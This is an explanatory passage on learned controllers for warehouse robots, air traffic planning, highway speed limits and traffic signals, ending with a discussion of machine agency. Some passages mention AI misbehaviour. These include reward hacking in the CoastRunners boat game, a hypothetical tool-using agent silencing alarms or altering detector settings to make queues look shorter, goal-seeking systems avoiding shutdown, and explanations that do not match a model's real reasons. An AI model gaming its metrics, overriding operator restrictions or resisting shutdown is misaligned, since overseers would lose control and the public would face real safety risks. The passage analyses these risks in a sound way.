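### DeepFleet

Amazon has hundreds of thousands of mobile robots, which carry shelves of goods to workstations on its storage floors and packages to chutes on its sorting floors. The company trained its DeepFleet models on records of these movements, including each robot's position, heading, destination and load. The models use recent data to predict what the robots will do next.

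The team built four versions to find out how much of the floor a model needs as input. The robot-centric model predicts one robot's next action from its surroundings, including its 30 nearest neighbours. A simple program then applies the predicted actions one robot at a time, and a robot waits if another has already reserved the cells it needs. The robot-floor model also predicts each robot's actions but uses information from the whole floor. The image-floor model treats the floor as a picture with one pixel for each location and predicts the next picture, much as a video model would. The graph-floor model represents the floor as a network of locations joined by the moves a robot is allowed to make.

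For the test, the team held back seven days of data from seven warehouse floors. Each model predicted the robots' movements 60 seconds ahead, and the team compared the predictions with what had happened:

| Model | Parameters (adjustable numbers) | Training data in robot-hours | Average position error | Congestion error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | 97 million | about 5 million | 8.7 m | 3.4% |
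| Robot-floor | 840 million | about 700,000 | 16.1 m | 9.6% |
| Image-floor | 900 million | about 3 million | 25.0 m | 186.6% |
| Graph-floor | 13 million | about 2 million | 10.8 m | 14.2% |

The position error is more forgiving than it looks, because the team first stretched the timing of the two paths to get the best match. A robot predicted to take the right route slightly late would lose little. The congestion error concerns the share of travel time that robots lose to one another:

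congestion delay = (actual travel time − travel time with no other robots in the way) / actual travel time

If a trip takes 100 seconds but would take 80 on an empty floor, the delay is 20 per cent of the trip time. A forecast that is off by 3.4 per cent of that figure would be about 19.3 or 20.7 per cent, which is probably close enough to be useful for planning.

The robot-centric model did best on most measures although it had the narrowest view, while the robot-floor model best predicted when robots would load and unload. The image-floor model predicted large jumps in robots' positions from one second to the next. The team concluded that giving every robot a view of the whole floor wastes parameters, since congestion spreads from neighbour to neighbour. But they caution against comparing the models directly, because they sized them to fit the available hardware and trained them on different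 amounts of data.

All of these are tests of prediction. When Amazon announced DeepFleet in July 2025, it also claimed that the model would improve its robots' travel efficiency by 10 per cent. *DEEPFLEET* doesn't test that claim. It describes congestion forecasting and adaptive routing as applications the models are meant to support.

The robot-centric model learned to copy what robots did under Amazon's existing software, so even a perfect copy would reproduce the same traffic jams. To reduce them and shorten journeys, a planner would have to propose different routes or task assignments, use the model to predict the congestion under each, and choose the best. The robots would then move in ways that are rare in the training data, where the model's forecasts may be worse. A convincing test of the 10 per cent figure would compare similar floors over the same weeks, with and without the new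 planner.

### Planning the airspace

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft safely apart, while traffic managers decide hours ahead how many flights an airport or a stretch of airspace can take. The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) new planning software, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), is for the traffic managers.

Air traffic managers want earlier warning of storms because the resulting delays can last for hours after the weather clears. Suppose an airport can land 40 flights an hour and has 36 scheduled. A storm cuts its capacity to 24 for two hours, leaving 24 flights waiting. After the storm, the airport has only four spare landings an hour, so it needs six hours to catch up. A good forecast lets managers hold some flights at the gate and reroute others before takeoff, saving the fuel they would have burned circling. But if managers hold flights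 for a storm that misses the airport, those flights' landing slots are wasted.

The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes the software as a planning layer that works alongside existing systems. It combines what the FAA counts as about 200 data streams, including airline schedules, weather and airport capacity, to predict where too many flights will need the same airspace. It then recommends routes and departure times and updates them during the day. Its stated aims include punctual flights, lower fuel use and more room for new airlines, but the description doesn't explain how SMART weighs these aims against each other. The plan that saves the most fuel might delay one airline's passengers to help another's.

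Three companies built digital twins of US airspace for the project, according to CAPA's *US FAA Administrator* (2026). These are computer models of the airspace, used to predict how traffic will flow. In June 2026 the FAA chose one of the companies, Air Space Intelligence, for a 12-year, $875 million contract that also covers the traffic-flow system SMART runs on. The company already supplied Alaska Airlines and other carriers with a similar tool, Flyways, for planning their own flights. In an interview for KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026), its chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, compared SMART to a chess aid that helps traffic managers see four or five moves ahead.

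SMART began limited operations on 21 September 2026 in the airspace around Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington airports. On 10 November the FAA announced its extension to all 22 en-route centres, which handle high-altitude traffic across the country.

People review every recommendation before it takes effect. According to AVweb, FAA specialists in Washington analyse the output and send recommendations to the national command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. The command centre passes them to local facilities, where managers decide whether to use them. Air traffic controllers remain responsible for separating aircraft.

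The FAA said that by the time of the November announcement SMART had helped to reroute 180 flights, saving an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each. That is fewer than four flights a day and about 30 hours of flying time in total. Infobae's *Estados Unidos usará IA en todo su espacio aéreo para reordenar vuelos* (2026) points out that the agency didn't explain how it calculated the savings or what it compared them with. The FAA also didn't say how often local facilities accepted a recommendation. If managers accepted only the most obviously good recommendations, the average would overstate the quality of the others. It would also leave out any delay that a rerouted flight caused to other flights.

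### The dispute over testing

On 9 October more than two dozen lawmakers asked the FAA to suspend SMART around Washington. In their letter (Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026), they said they had seen no reports of safety evaluations or tests. They had also heard that some frontline staff learned of the launch only days before, or not at all. They objected to the location because a collision between a passenger jet and a military helicopter had killed 67 people near Reagan National in January 2025.

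The lawmakers wanted to know how SMART would perform in severe weather or during an equipment failure, according to AVweb's *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool*. They also asked what standards it had to meet before the FAA used it elsewhere, and who would be responsible if a recommendation contributed to an accident. A few days later, 23 House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the FAA's safety assessments.

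Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy replied on television that SMART was essentially "dumb AI" and that air traffic controllers would always control the airspace (Shepardson, *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*). His department said the software makes scheduling recommendations and doesn't actively manage aircraft in flight. SMART is meant to reduce delays and cancellations rather than to improve safety, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*.

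This is a reasonable answer to the fear that software will steer two aircraft into each other. A poor recommendation should usually cause only delays, because air traffic controllers still have to keep the flights apart. But the lawmakers had also asked about the effect on those controllers, who are already understaffed. A reroute that looks efficient on a map could send ten more aircraft to a team already struggling with its workload. SMART may avoid this because its data include staffing levels, and test results would show whether it does.

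The request to the auditors also raised the concern that SMART might "hallucinate safety-critical information". Hallucination usually refers to language models making up facts. According to Davis, in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*, SMART uses predictive rather than generative AI. It is therefore unlikely to make up facts in this way, but it can still be wrong about when a storm will arrive, and a wrong forecast may look as convincing on a screen as a correct one.

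The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, took no position on SMART. It told WWNO for *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) that it had played no part in the design, testing or implementation and so couldn't comment on the effect on its members. Its president, Nick Daniels, had been more positive about the general idea in April. He insisted in AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September* that people would separate aircraft, but said they had lacked a system for managing the airspace "before the day even begins". Dave Riley, a retired FAA controller, called SMART a step in the right direction but doubted it would do much about the staff shortage.

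The lawmakers had asked about a planned 90-day evaluation, which would have run until 20 December if it began at the launch. The nationwide extension came on day 50. Officials said that phased operational testing, staff training and assessments had come first, but the November announcement left the lawmakers' questions about testing and training unanswered.

On 24 November a group of 24 House Democrats wrote again, asking for the data the FAA had used to validate SMART and for its plans in case the software failed. They also mentioned the nationwide ground stop of 13 November, which the FAA attributes to a telecommunications failure unrelated to SMART. According to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*, the agency declined to comment on the letter and said it would respond to the lawmakers directly.

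## Controllers that learn: reinforcement learning and language models

A planning controller searches for a good plan while it is controlling traffic. A learned controller does most of that work beforehand, in training. At the roadside it only has to run the latest measurements through a formula, which usually takes a fraction of a second.

### Learning from rewards

Most learned traffic controllers come from reinforcement learning. At each step the policy receives measurements and picks an action. The simulator then returns a number, the reward, which is higher when things have gone well by the developers' measure. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time:

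total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose traffic has stopped a mile beyond a motorway sign that can show 70 mph or 50. Showing 70 earns 2 points now because cars keep moving, then loses 5 at the next step because they have to brake hard. Showing 50 earns nothing at either step. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, showing 70 is worth 2 − 4.5 = −2.5 points, so 50 is the better choice. With γ at 0.3, it is worth 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and training would favour 70.

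A policy gives each possible action a probability. Before training, it chooses almost at random, and training raises the probability of actions that brought more reward than expected. A popular training method, proximal policy optimization, keeps each adjustment small so that one lucky run can't change the policy drastically. With a typical setting, raising an action's probability from 30 per cent to 36 per cent in one round can improve the training score, but raising it further adds nothing.

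### Speed limits on Interstate 24

Tennessee's transport department uses variable speed limits on 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville to slow drivers before they reach a queue. The road carries about 160,000 vehicles a day. On 8 March 2024, a learned controller from Vanderbilt University took over setting the limits. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first system of its kind on a real road. The controller was still running when the paper was published.

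The road has 67 overhead gantries with signs, about half a mile apart. Each has its own controller, but all 67 use the same policy. (The team calls them "agents", which in this field means only that each one receives measurements and chooses actions.) Every 30 seconds a controller takes in five numbers:

- the average traffic speed near its own sign
- the occupancy there, which is the share of time that a vehicle is in front of the detector
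- the average speed near the next sign upstream, where the traffic is coming from
- the occupancy near that upstream sign
- the limit chosen for the next sign downstream, where the traffic is heading

Each controller sets a speed limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. The software runs the controllers in order, starting at the downstream end of the road, so that each one has its downstream neighbour's limit when it needs it. Together the controllers make about 193,000 decisions a day. No controller has data on a queue five miles ahead, so it can respond to one only after the controllers in between have lowered their limits in turn.

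The reward is a weighted sum of three terms. The adaptability term penalizes high speed limits in congested traffic, and the safety term rewards limits that step down gradually before a queue, such as 60, 50, 40 and 30 mph. The mobility term rewards high limits when the road is clear. Without it, a policy that showed 30 mph at all times would score well.

The team trained the policy on a simulated seven-mile stretch with eight signs before a busy on-ramp. In the first hour, 1,850 cars arrived per lane, enough to form a queue. Half as many arrived in the second hour, so that the queue could clear. Only 5 per cent of the simulated drivers chose to obey the signs, but drivers who slowed down also held up the cars behind them. The team then tested the policy on a simulated copy of the westbound road with 34 signs, without retraining it, because every sign runs the same formula on local data.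 For two months from January 2024, the policy also ran on live measurements without controlling the signs.

### Masks and safety guards

The safety reward encourages gradual steps but can't guarantee them. US federal rules allow a drop of at most 10 mph from one sign to the next as traffic approaches a slowdown, so the engineers placed a mask after the policy to remove forbidden choices. If the next sign downstream shows 40, this one may show at most 50, and the mask removes 60 and 70. Suppose the policy had given these probabilities:

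| Limit | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the mask | 5% | 10% | 25% | 40% | 20% |
| After the mask | 12.5% | 25% | 62.5% | 0 | 0 |

The probabilities of the three permitted limits add up to only 40 per cent, so the software scales them up to total 100 per cent. It can no longer select 60, the limit to which the policy gave the highest probability.

Safety guards then check the chosen limit. One keeps it close to the actual speed of traffic. If the policy picks 30 while cars are travelling at 44, the guard raises the limit to 50, the next multiple of ten, provided the sign downstream allows it. It also lowers a limit of 70 in crowded traffic. The road authority wanted limits that it could easily explain to drivers, even though this rules out some schemes for smoothing stop-and-go waves. Another guard applies the legal maximum, which is 55 or 65 on some stretches.

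The last guard removes isolated peaks in the posted speed limits, such as the 60 in 30, 60, 50, which would have drivers speed up for half a mile and then slow down again. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a guard that replaces the peak with the lower of its two neighbours, giving 30, 30, 50. The formula in the 2025 paper uses the higher neighbour, giving 30, 50, 50. Both versions remove the peak, and one of them may be a misprint.

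The team says that the policy's choice reached the road unaltered up to 98 per cent of the time. That figure is for whole days at signs with the usual 70 mph maximum:

| Share of decisions that no guard changed | Westbound | Eastbound |
|---|---|---|
| All signs, all day | 81.3% | 87.4% |
| All signs, peak hours | 78.4% | 84.4% |
| Signs with a 70 mph maximum, all day | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| Signs with a 70 mph maximum, peak hours | 93.0% | 86.5% |

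The figures for all signs are lower mainly because the policy keeps choosing 70 where the legal maximum is 55 or 65, which is easy to correct. The peak hours are more revealing because at three in the morning 70 is nearly always right and the guards rarely need to change it. In the eastbound rush hour they changed about one decision in seven, even at the 70 mph signs. The table also counts a masked choice as the policy's own, so it doesn't show how often the policy would have chosen a forbidden limit without the mask.

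A decision that no guard changes may still be bad. The guard that compares speed limits with traffic speeds acts only when the policy picks 30 or 70, so a sign could show 50 above traffic moving at 20 without any guard changing it.

### Warnings and crashes

Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested whether the signs warned drivers in time. They counted a warning as successful if a sign showed 30 as a car passed and the car's speed then fell below 30 before the next sign. They used 276 cameras along four miles of the road to reconstruct speeds in detail, then traced simulated cars through the reconstructed traffic. On 15 weekday mornings in June 2024, the learned controller gave a warning in 88.6 per cent of the cases that needed one. The fixed-rule algorithm that used to run the signs, working in the background on the same traffic, did so in 74.4 per cent. False warnings were rare with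 both, at 1.6 and 1.7 per cent.

The learned controller's success rate appeared to be 98 per cent when the team scored it against the same roadside radar data it used as input. The radar data are averages, so a brief slowdown can be missing from both the input and the test. Giving the same policy camera data as input raised its true success rate from 88.6 to 94 per cent. This improvement from better sensors was more than a third as large as the improvement from the new algorithm.

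The learned controller also reacted faster to crashes and other unexpected jams, 546 of which the team marked by hand in the first half of 2024. It responded in under a minute on average, compared with 2.15 minutes for the old algorithm, a reduction the team puts at 75 per cent. Incidents appeared in the control room's log more than nine minutes after they began. Some staff now treat an unexpected slowdown on the signs as an alert and check the cameras.

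Crashes are harder to interpret. The paper's abstract gives a preliminary fall of 26 per cent in the crash rate, but the detailed results look different. They compare the year after the signs came into use, in June 2023, with the year before:

| Crashes per month | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Where signs had lowered the limit, or would have | 18.4 | 15.8 |
| Elsewhere and at other times | 23.6 | 26.5 |
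| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 |

Crashes fell by 14 per cent where the signs were active and rose by 12 per cent where they weren't. The headline figure may come from adding these two changes to get 26, but the total number of crashes hardly changed. Traffic grew by 6.6 per cent over the same period, so the risk per journey probably fell a little. Secondary crashes, which happen in the aftermath of an earlier one, halved from 7.2 to 3.6 a month.

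These figures do not isolate the effect of the learning method, because the team pooled the periods before and after the switch from the old algorithm. The old algorithm, which used fixed rules, ran the signs until March 2024, more than eight of the twelve months after the launch, so any safety benefit in the figures comes mostly from that period.

### Learned traffic signals

Evidence for learned traffic signals comes mostly from simulation. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for one hypothetical junction with the full set of rings and barriers that North American signals use. The controller received the number of vehicles in each lane and the length of the current green, and chose which pair of phases to run next. A mask removed the pairs that the barriers forbid.

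The learned controller cut average delay by 11 to 32 per cent, depending on the traffic movement, compared with detector-driven control whose settings the researchers had optimised. That is a stronger baseline than the fixed timers used in many such studies. However, the learned controller had an exact count of the vehicles in every lane, which a few wire loops can't provide, so part of the gain may come from better data.

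The researchers then changed where the traffic came from and where it was going. A policy trained on one pattern of journeys handled similar patterns but did worse on very different ones. A policy trained on a variety of patterns beat detector-driven control even on unfamiliar traffic. A city would therefore need to train its controller on traffic from roadworks and football matches as well as ordinary weekdays.

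Researchers simulated 12 junctions on Sheppard Avenue in Toronto and used reinforcement learning to train signals that also respond to congestion further upstream, with less weight the further away it is. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Simulation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Traffic Signal Control in Toronto, Canada* (2026), the total time vehicles spent on the network fell by roughly 18 per cent, from about 2,303 hours to 1,878. The researchers calibrated the simulated traffic with real counts, but compared their method with the city's existing signal plan, which may have been out of date.

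A field pilot in San Anselmo, California, had a bigger result. In August 2025 the town put an AI controller in charge of the busiest junction in Marin County. Time spent in traffic there fell by about 30 per cent, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026). The department describes a planning system that tracks vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians, simulates the next stretch of traffic up to ten times a second, and picks the best of the permitted signal plans. It doesn't mention reinforcement learning, so the pilot can't confirm the Toronto result.

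### The simulation gap

Policies often do worse on the road than in the simulator where they were trained, a difference known as the simulation gap. To measure one cause of it, Zhang and colleagues compared samples of a policy's inputs from ten simulated runs with samples from ten real rush hours on Interstate 24. The real inputs varied from day to day, but they differed more from the simulated ones.

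Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Signal*, trained signal controllers in one simulator and tested them in another, which they altered in one respect at a time to find out which differences do the most harm. They changed the detector readings, the time a command took to have effect, the behaviour of drivers, or the authority's definition of success. They used ten road networks based on places in the United States, Germany and China. Every kind of change made the controllers perform worse.

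Delayed commands hurt performance the most. Suppose cars reach a side road every five seconds, and in the simulator the policy switches the green light to the main road as soon as the side-road queue clears. If the real equipment takes 20 seconds to respond, the side road stays green for 20 seconds too long. Four more cars arrive in that time and take a total of eight seconds to leave, so for the other 12 seconds, traffic on the main road waits while no one uses the green light.

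A controller can compensate for a delay by predicting what the queue will be when its command takes effect and acting on that prediction. Al Rafi and colleagues found that this removed most of the harm caused by the delay, even when the prediction was based on a delay of 20 seconds and the real one was up to 60. Training the policy with a delay but without this prediction helped much less.

They had no such success with the other differences. A remedy for noisy detectors or unfamiliar driving might work on one network and make things worse on another. When detectors failed altogether, even the best remedy tended to make a controller perform worse than it did with none. An engineer therefore can't assume that a general-purpose fix has closed the gap. The "real world" in these tests was also a simulator, with no pedestrians, so actual streets may present further problems.

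### Rewards for the wrong thing

Even a perfect simulator can't help if the reward leaves out something that matters, a fault called reward misspecification. For example, a developer might take away one point at every step for each waiting car. One car is waiting on the side road, and letting it through would hold up eight main-road cars for two steps. With γ at 0.9, the costs are:

serve the side road: 8 + 0.9 × 8 = 15.2

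never serve it: 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10

The best policy by this measure keeps the driver at red for as long as the main road stays busy. If γ is 0.99, as in the study by Kwesiga and colleagues, the total penalty for waiting forever is 100, and the side road gets a green light. Nobody would intend to leave the driver stuck, but a developer could cause it by choosing a value of γ that looks harmless. The average waiting time would still look good because only one driver is affected.

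OpenAI researchers reported in 2016 that they had trained a policy to maximise its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. They expected it to race, but the boat circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared, and never finished the course. It kept catching fire and crashing into other boats, yet it scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average.

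Road authorities face a less obvious version of this problem because they care about things that a simulator may not calculate. In one set of tests, Al Rafi and colleagues trained controllers on the usual traffic measures and then scored them on a hidden objective that could include emissions, near-collisions or fairness. The controllers always did worse than one trained on the hidden objective itself. Estimating the authority's actual priorities from trial runs and then retraining improved the results, but the other two remedies tested made them worse overall.

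### False vehicle reports

A learned controller also depends on accurate data. Researchers led by Raphael Stern at the University of Minnesota simulated four junctions in Hennepin County and gave a learned controller false vehicle counts, as an attacker might. The controller had done better than a fixed timer in normal traffic, but the false counts quickly worsened its performance and did not affect the timer. CCAT, a transport research centre at the University of Michigan, describes the results in *Research probes cyber risks in next-generation traffic signals*.

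False traffic data can't affect a timer, because a timer doesn't measure traffic. The study compared only these two controllers, so it doesn't show whether learning adds to the danger. An ordinary detector-driven signal would presumably also respond to cars that don't exist. Stern suggests comparing counts between neighbouring junctions, because cars that leave one should reach the next.

### Language models at the junction

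The controllers described so far accept only the measurements their designers planned for. The five numbers used on Interstate 24, for example, cannot indicate that a school bus has stopped in the eastbound lane. A language model can take a written report of the bus as input and produce reasons for its choice in words.

*Traffic-R1* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a small language model, with three billion parameters, built to control traffic signals. Its input is a text that lists, for each green signal it could choose, how many cars are queuing and how many are approaching at various distances. The text can also include incident reports and messages from neighbouring junctions. The model writes out some reasoning and then names one of four signals. In the simulated tests, each choice gave 15 seconds of green followed by five seconds of yellow and red.

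The team trained the model in two stages. They first assembled 3,000 traffic situations, each paired with a signal that human experts had approved, and rewarded the model for choosing that signal. They supplied no reasoning for it to copy. They then had the model control a simulated grid of 16 junctions and rewarded it for shorter queues and waits.

On five sets of traffic data from two Chinese cities, Traffic-R1 produced shorter average travel times than any other controller that had not trained on those data. Its times were only 1.5 to 7 per cent shorter than those of max pressure, a simple fixed-rule method from 2013 that gives a green light to the movement with the longest queue, after allowing for the queue on the road beyond.

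The team also says that Traffic-R1 beats conventional learned controllers that trained on the test data, but in the team's own results one of those controllers, Advanced-CoLight, had shorter travel times on three of the five sets. Advanced-CoLight's average travel times with and without that extra training also differ by exactly 100, 110, 100, 200 and 200 seconds. Separate simulation runs are unlikely to produce such round differences, so somebody needs to repeat the comparison.

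A language model should have the advantage in handling incidents. In a test based on real reports, Traffic-R1 chose the same response as human traffic managers in 85 per cent of local incidents. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger general-purpose model with no traffic training, did so in 93 per cent. In simulations, emergency vehicles took an average of 216 seconds to get through under Traffic-R1, compared with 288 under max pressure.

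Zou and colleagues then tried the model at ten junctions in an unnamed Chinese city, alternating it weekly with manual control for six weeks. In the weekday evening rush, the average queue fell from 34.5 to 31.3 and the longest from 50.3 to 48.1. Daily staff time dropped from over two hours to about half an hour.

Traffic-R1 did a different job in the trial than in the simulations. Other software forecast the next day's traffic, Traffic-R1 drew up a timing plan from the forecast, and human experts approved the plan before use. The model could also respond to incidents as they happened, but only under supervision. The team considers direct control infeasible on public roads because of safety rules. The trial is therefore evidence for an advisory system, and the shorter queues resulted from the forecast, the model and the experts together.

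One difficulty in training such models is that most changes of the lights alter the queue only slightly, so a good choice earns barely more reward than a mediocre one. *OracleTSC* (Jacob, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by subtracting a fixed hurdle from every reward. With a hurdle of 3, a choice that shortens the queue by one car scores −2 and a choice that shortens it by eight scores 5. Training then concentrates on the choices that shorten the queue substantially.

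The input and output resemble Traffic-R1's, with the two previous traffic states and signals added. In simulation, their training cut travel time by 75 per cent and queues by 67 per cent. These reductions are relative to the same model before training, which is a weak baseline because a general-purpose model has had no practice at controlling traffic. Jacob and colleagues want to improve controllers that give reasons, and they say explicitly that they don't claim to beat the best conventional learned controllers.

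### Slow answers, changing answers and doubtful reasons

Language models take time to write out their reasons. In the Chinese trial, Traffic-R1 needed less than two seconds on average to produce 437 tokens (words or parts of words), which is fast enough for a choice every 20 seconds. At the same rate, an answer of 2,000 tokens could take about nine seconds. Developers can cut off long answers, but then they need a rule for what the lights do when no decision arrives.

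A language model may also give different answers to the same question, because it normally picks each word partly at random. Jacob and colleagues found that when their model was uncertain, identical traffic could lead to different explanations and different signals. They call this reasoning drift, and longer reasoning didn't prevent it. A model that makes 180 decisions an hour and picks its usual signal 95 per cent of the time will pick a different one about nine times an hour.

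To reduce the drift, they had the model answer each question several times during training and rewarded agreement among the answers. That makes a controller easier to test, because test results are more likely to hold later. The answers can still be wrong, since a model that always chose the same bad signal would earn the full reward for agreement.

The reasons a language model gives for a decision may not be what caused it. Zou and colleagues make this criticism of systems in which a language model explains another controller's choices afterwards. Traffic-R1 generates its reasoning before making a choice, so the reasoning can affect the choice, but it may still not accurately explain it.

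In one example published as good reasoning, the model picks the north–south signal because students are waiting to cross, and describes it as a pedestrian crossing signal. Its instructions, however, define that signal as a green for cars going straight on. The choice may still be right, since pedestrians often cross alongside parallel traffic, but an engineer who relied on the explanation would be wrong about what the lights did.

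Engineers can test a model's explanation by changing the fact it relies on. In another published example, the model gives east–west traffic the green, with an approaching ambulance as the stated reason, although 20 vehicles are waiting to the north. Engineers could delete the ambulance from the input and run the model again several times. If east–west traffic still got the green, the ambulance probably wasn't the reason.

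The Interstate 24 policy produces no explanations, but in one way it is easier to examine than a language model, because it has only five inputs. If engineers divide each of the four traffic measurements into 20 levels and combine them with the five possible limits downstream, they get 800,000 cases, and a computer can list the policy's response to every one. A language model accepts any text, so it has too many possible inputs to list.

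A controller that accepts any text can still be limited to a few actions. In the simulations, Traffic-R1 could only choose one of four signals and send messages to neighbouring junctions, so the worst direct result of bad reasoning was a badly chosen green. A language-model agent that can use the signal-control software has more options. Asked to shorten the queues, it might change the detector settings or silence an alarm, much as DeBardeleben's agent might loosen a tolerance to get a simulation to finish. Its operators can instruct it not to do this, but removing its access to those controls would prevent it however the agent interpreted the instruction.

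## Controllers, agents and conscious beings

A thermostat regulates the temperature of a room. Whether it pursues a goal is a separate question, and so is whether it has conscious experiences. People easily confuse the three because a human controller regulates, pursues goals and has experiences.

Regulation is the easiest to check. A system regulates something if it measures a quantity and acts to keep it within limits, so a tester can disturb the quantity and watch whether the system corrects it. If someone opens a window in winter, the thermostat turns on the heating. A detector-driven signal regulates a queue similarly. A signal that runs on a timer doesn't regulate anything, because its commands don't depend on the traffic.

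### A thermostat with three beliefs

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", argued that even a thermostat can have beliefs. He ascribed three beliefs to it: the room is too cold, the room is too hot, and the room is OK. He also ascribed to it one goal, that the room should be OK, but no beliefs about the weather or about its own beliefs.

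McCarthy admitted that he was partly trying to provoke, and that people can understand a thermostat perfectly well without attributing beliefs to it. He thought it legitimate to say that a machine believes something if this conveys the same information as it would about a person, and useful if it helps someone predict or repair the machine. When the upstairs of his own house got too hot, he considered whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that the rooms were cold, or the furnace thermostat wrongly believed that the water was cold. Neither thermostat was mistaken, and the fault was a stuck valve.

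A technician could use the same reasoning at a junction where an empty side road keeps getting a green light. Either the controller "believes" that a car is waiting, which points to a faulty detector, or it has the right information and the fault lies between it and the lamps.

The philosopher John Searle found the idea ridiculous. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), he calls it his all-time favourite exaggerated claim about computers. But McCarthy had claimed less than Searle's mockery suggests, since he said we need not suppose that the thermostat understands the concept of "too cold".

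### Agents and devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed this way of talking into a general theory. Taking the intentional stance, as he called it, means predicting something's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Someone playing chess against a computer does this when they look for the computer's best move, which is much easier than tracing the currents in its circuits.

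Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice of stance into a calculation. They describe a device by its reactions, such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn right". They describe an agent by a goal, and assume that it usually takes the best action for reaching that goal. If the two descriptions start out equally likely, then:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

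One test of this method used a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to 1 that it was a device. A triangle that followed the walls was also classified as a device, although an onlooker might say it wanted to avoid the walls.

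A thermostat is a borderline case of an agent, because the mechanical description "heat the room when it is colder than the setting" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room close to the setting". The Go program AlphaGo is a clearer case. It includes a trained network that can play well without searching ahead. A mechanical description of that network would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and lets us predict its moves fairly well. A trained traffic policy might count as an agent for the same reason.

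Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that whether it helps to describe a system as having a goal depends on what the observer knows. An engineer who had a complete list of a policy's responses would gain little by also attributing a goal to it.

### The test of changed effects

Observed behaviour can also mislead. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it would not behave differently if the pipe were wider. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) therefore defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

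Their example is a mouse on an icy floor that can go left or right. It ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse's chances of getting it are:

going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

going left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

So the mouse goes right. If an experimenter changes the probability of cheese on the right to 0.1, the two results swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change goes left. A clockwork mouse that always runs right would get the cheese just as often at first, but after the change it would still run right.

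A thermostat fails this test. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still turn the cooler on in a cold room. But designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple systems often owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that created them.

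The same test applies to a junction. Suppose an electrician accidentally crosses two wires, so that the command for a main-road green gives the side road a green, and vice versa. The conflict monitor doesn't react, because the two greens never appear together.

| Controller | What it does after the wires are crossed | Is it an agent by this test? |
|---|---|---|
| Timer | Repeats the same sequence | No |
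| Planning controller | Sends the wrong commands until its model includes the change, then reverses them | Yes, if its model can be updated |
| Trained policy that no longer learns | Makes the same choices from the same measurements | Usually not |
| Language model with tools | May reverse its commands after reading a fault report or testing the lights | Yes, if it does adapt |

The planning controller might make things worse at first. It responds to a growing main-road queue by commanding more green for the main road, which gives the side road even more time. Once an engineer corrects the model, or the software infers the change from the queues, the same search selects the opposite commands.

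A policy that no longer learns can't make that correction. Training it at a junction with crossed wires would have produced a different policy, so Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent but generally not the finished policy. A finished policy could be an exception if it keeps a record of its recent commands and their results and was trained on junctions with many different faults, because it might then reverse its commands without further training.

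A language model's parameters usually stay fixed during use too, but its input can include the electrician's report. With suitable tools, it might also find the fault itself by sending a command, checking a camera and trying the opposite command. Engineers could test whether a particular model adapts by running it a hundred times with the report and a hundred times without, then comparing its commands. A model trained mainly to match signals to queues might ignore the report.

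A trained policy can count as an agent under one definition but not the other. Orseau and colleagues' method might treat it as an agent, which could be a good way to predict what it will do in ordinary traffic. Kenton and colleagues' test gives a better warning of what will happen when the wires are crossed.

A system that can adapt to crossed wires may also find ways around a restriction its operators imposed on purpose. Kenton and colleagues want to identify agents partly for this reason. They point out that pursuing a goal can have bad results in situations the designers didn't anticipate, and that acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown can help with many different goals.

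None of this requires conscious experience. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on the same definition and calls the property "functional agency" to distinguish it from agency that involves consciousness.

### The long-distance driver

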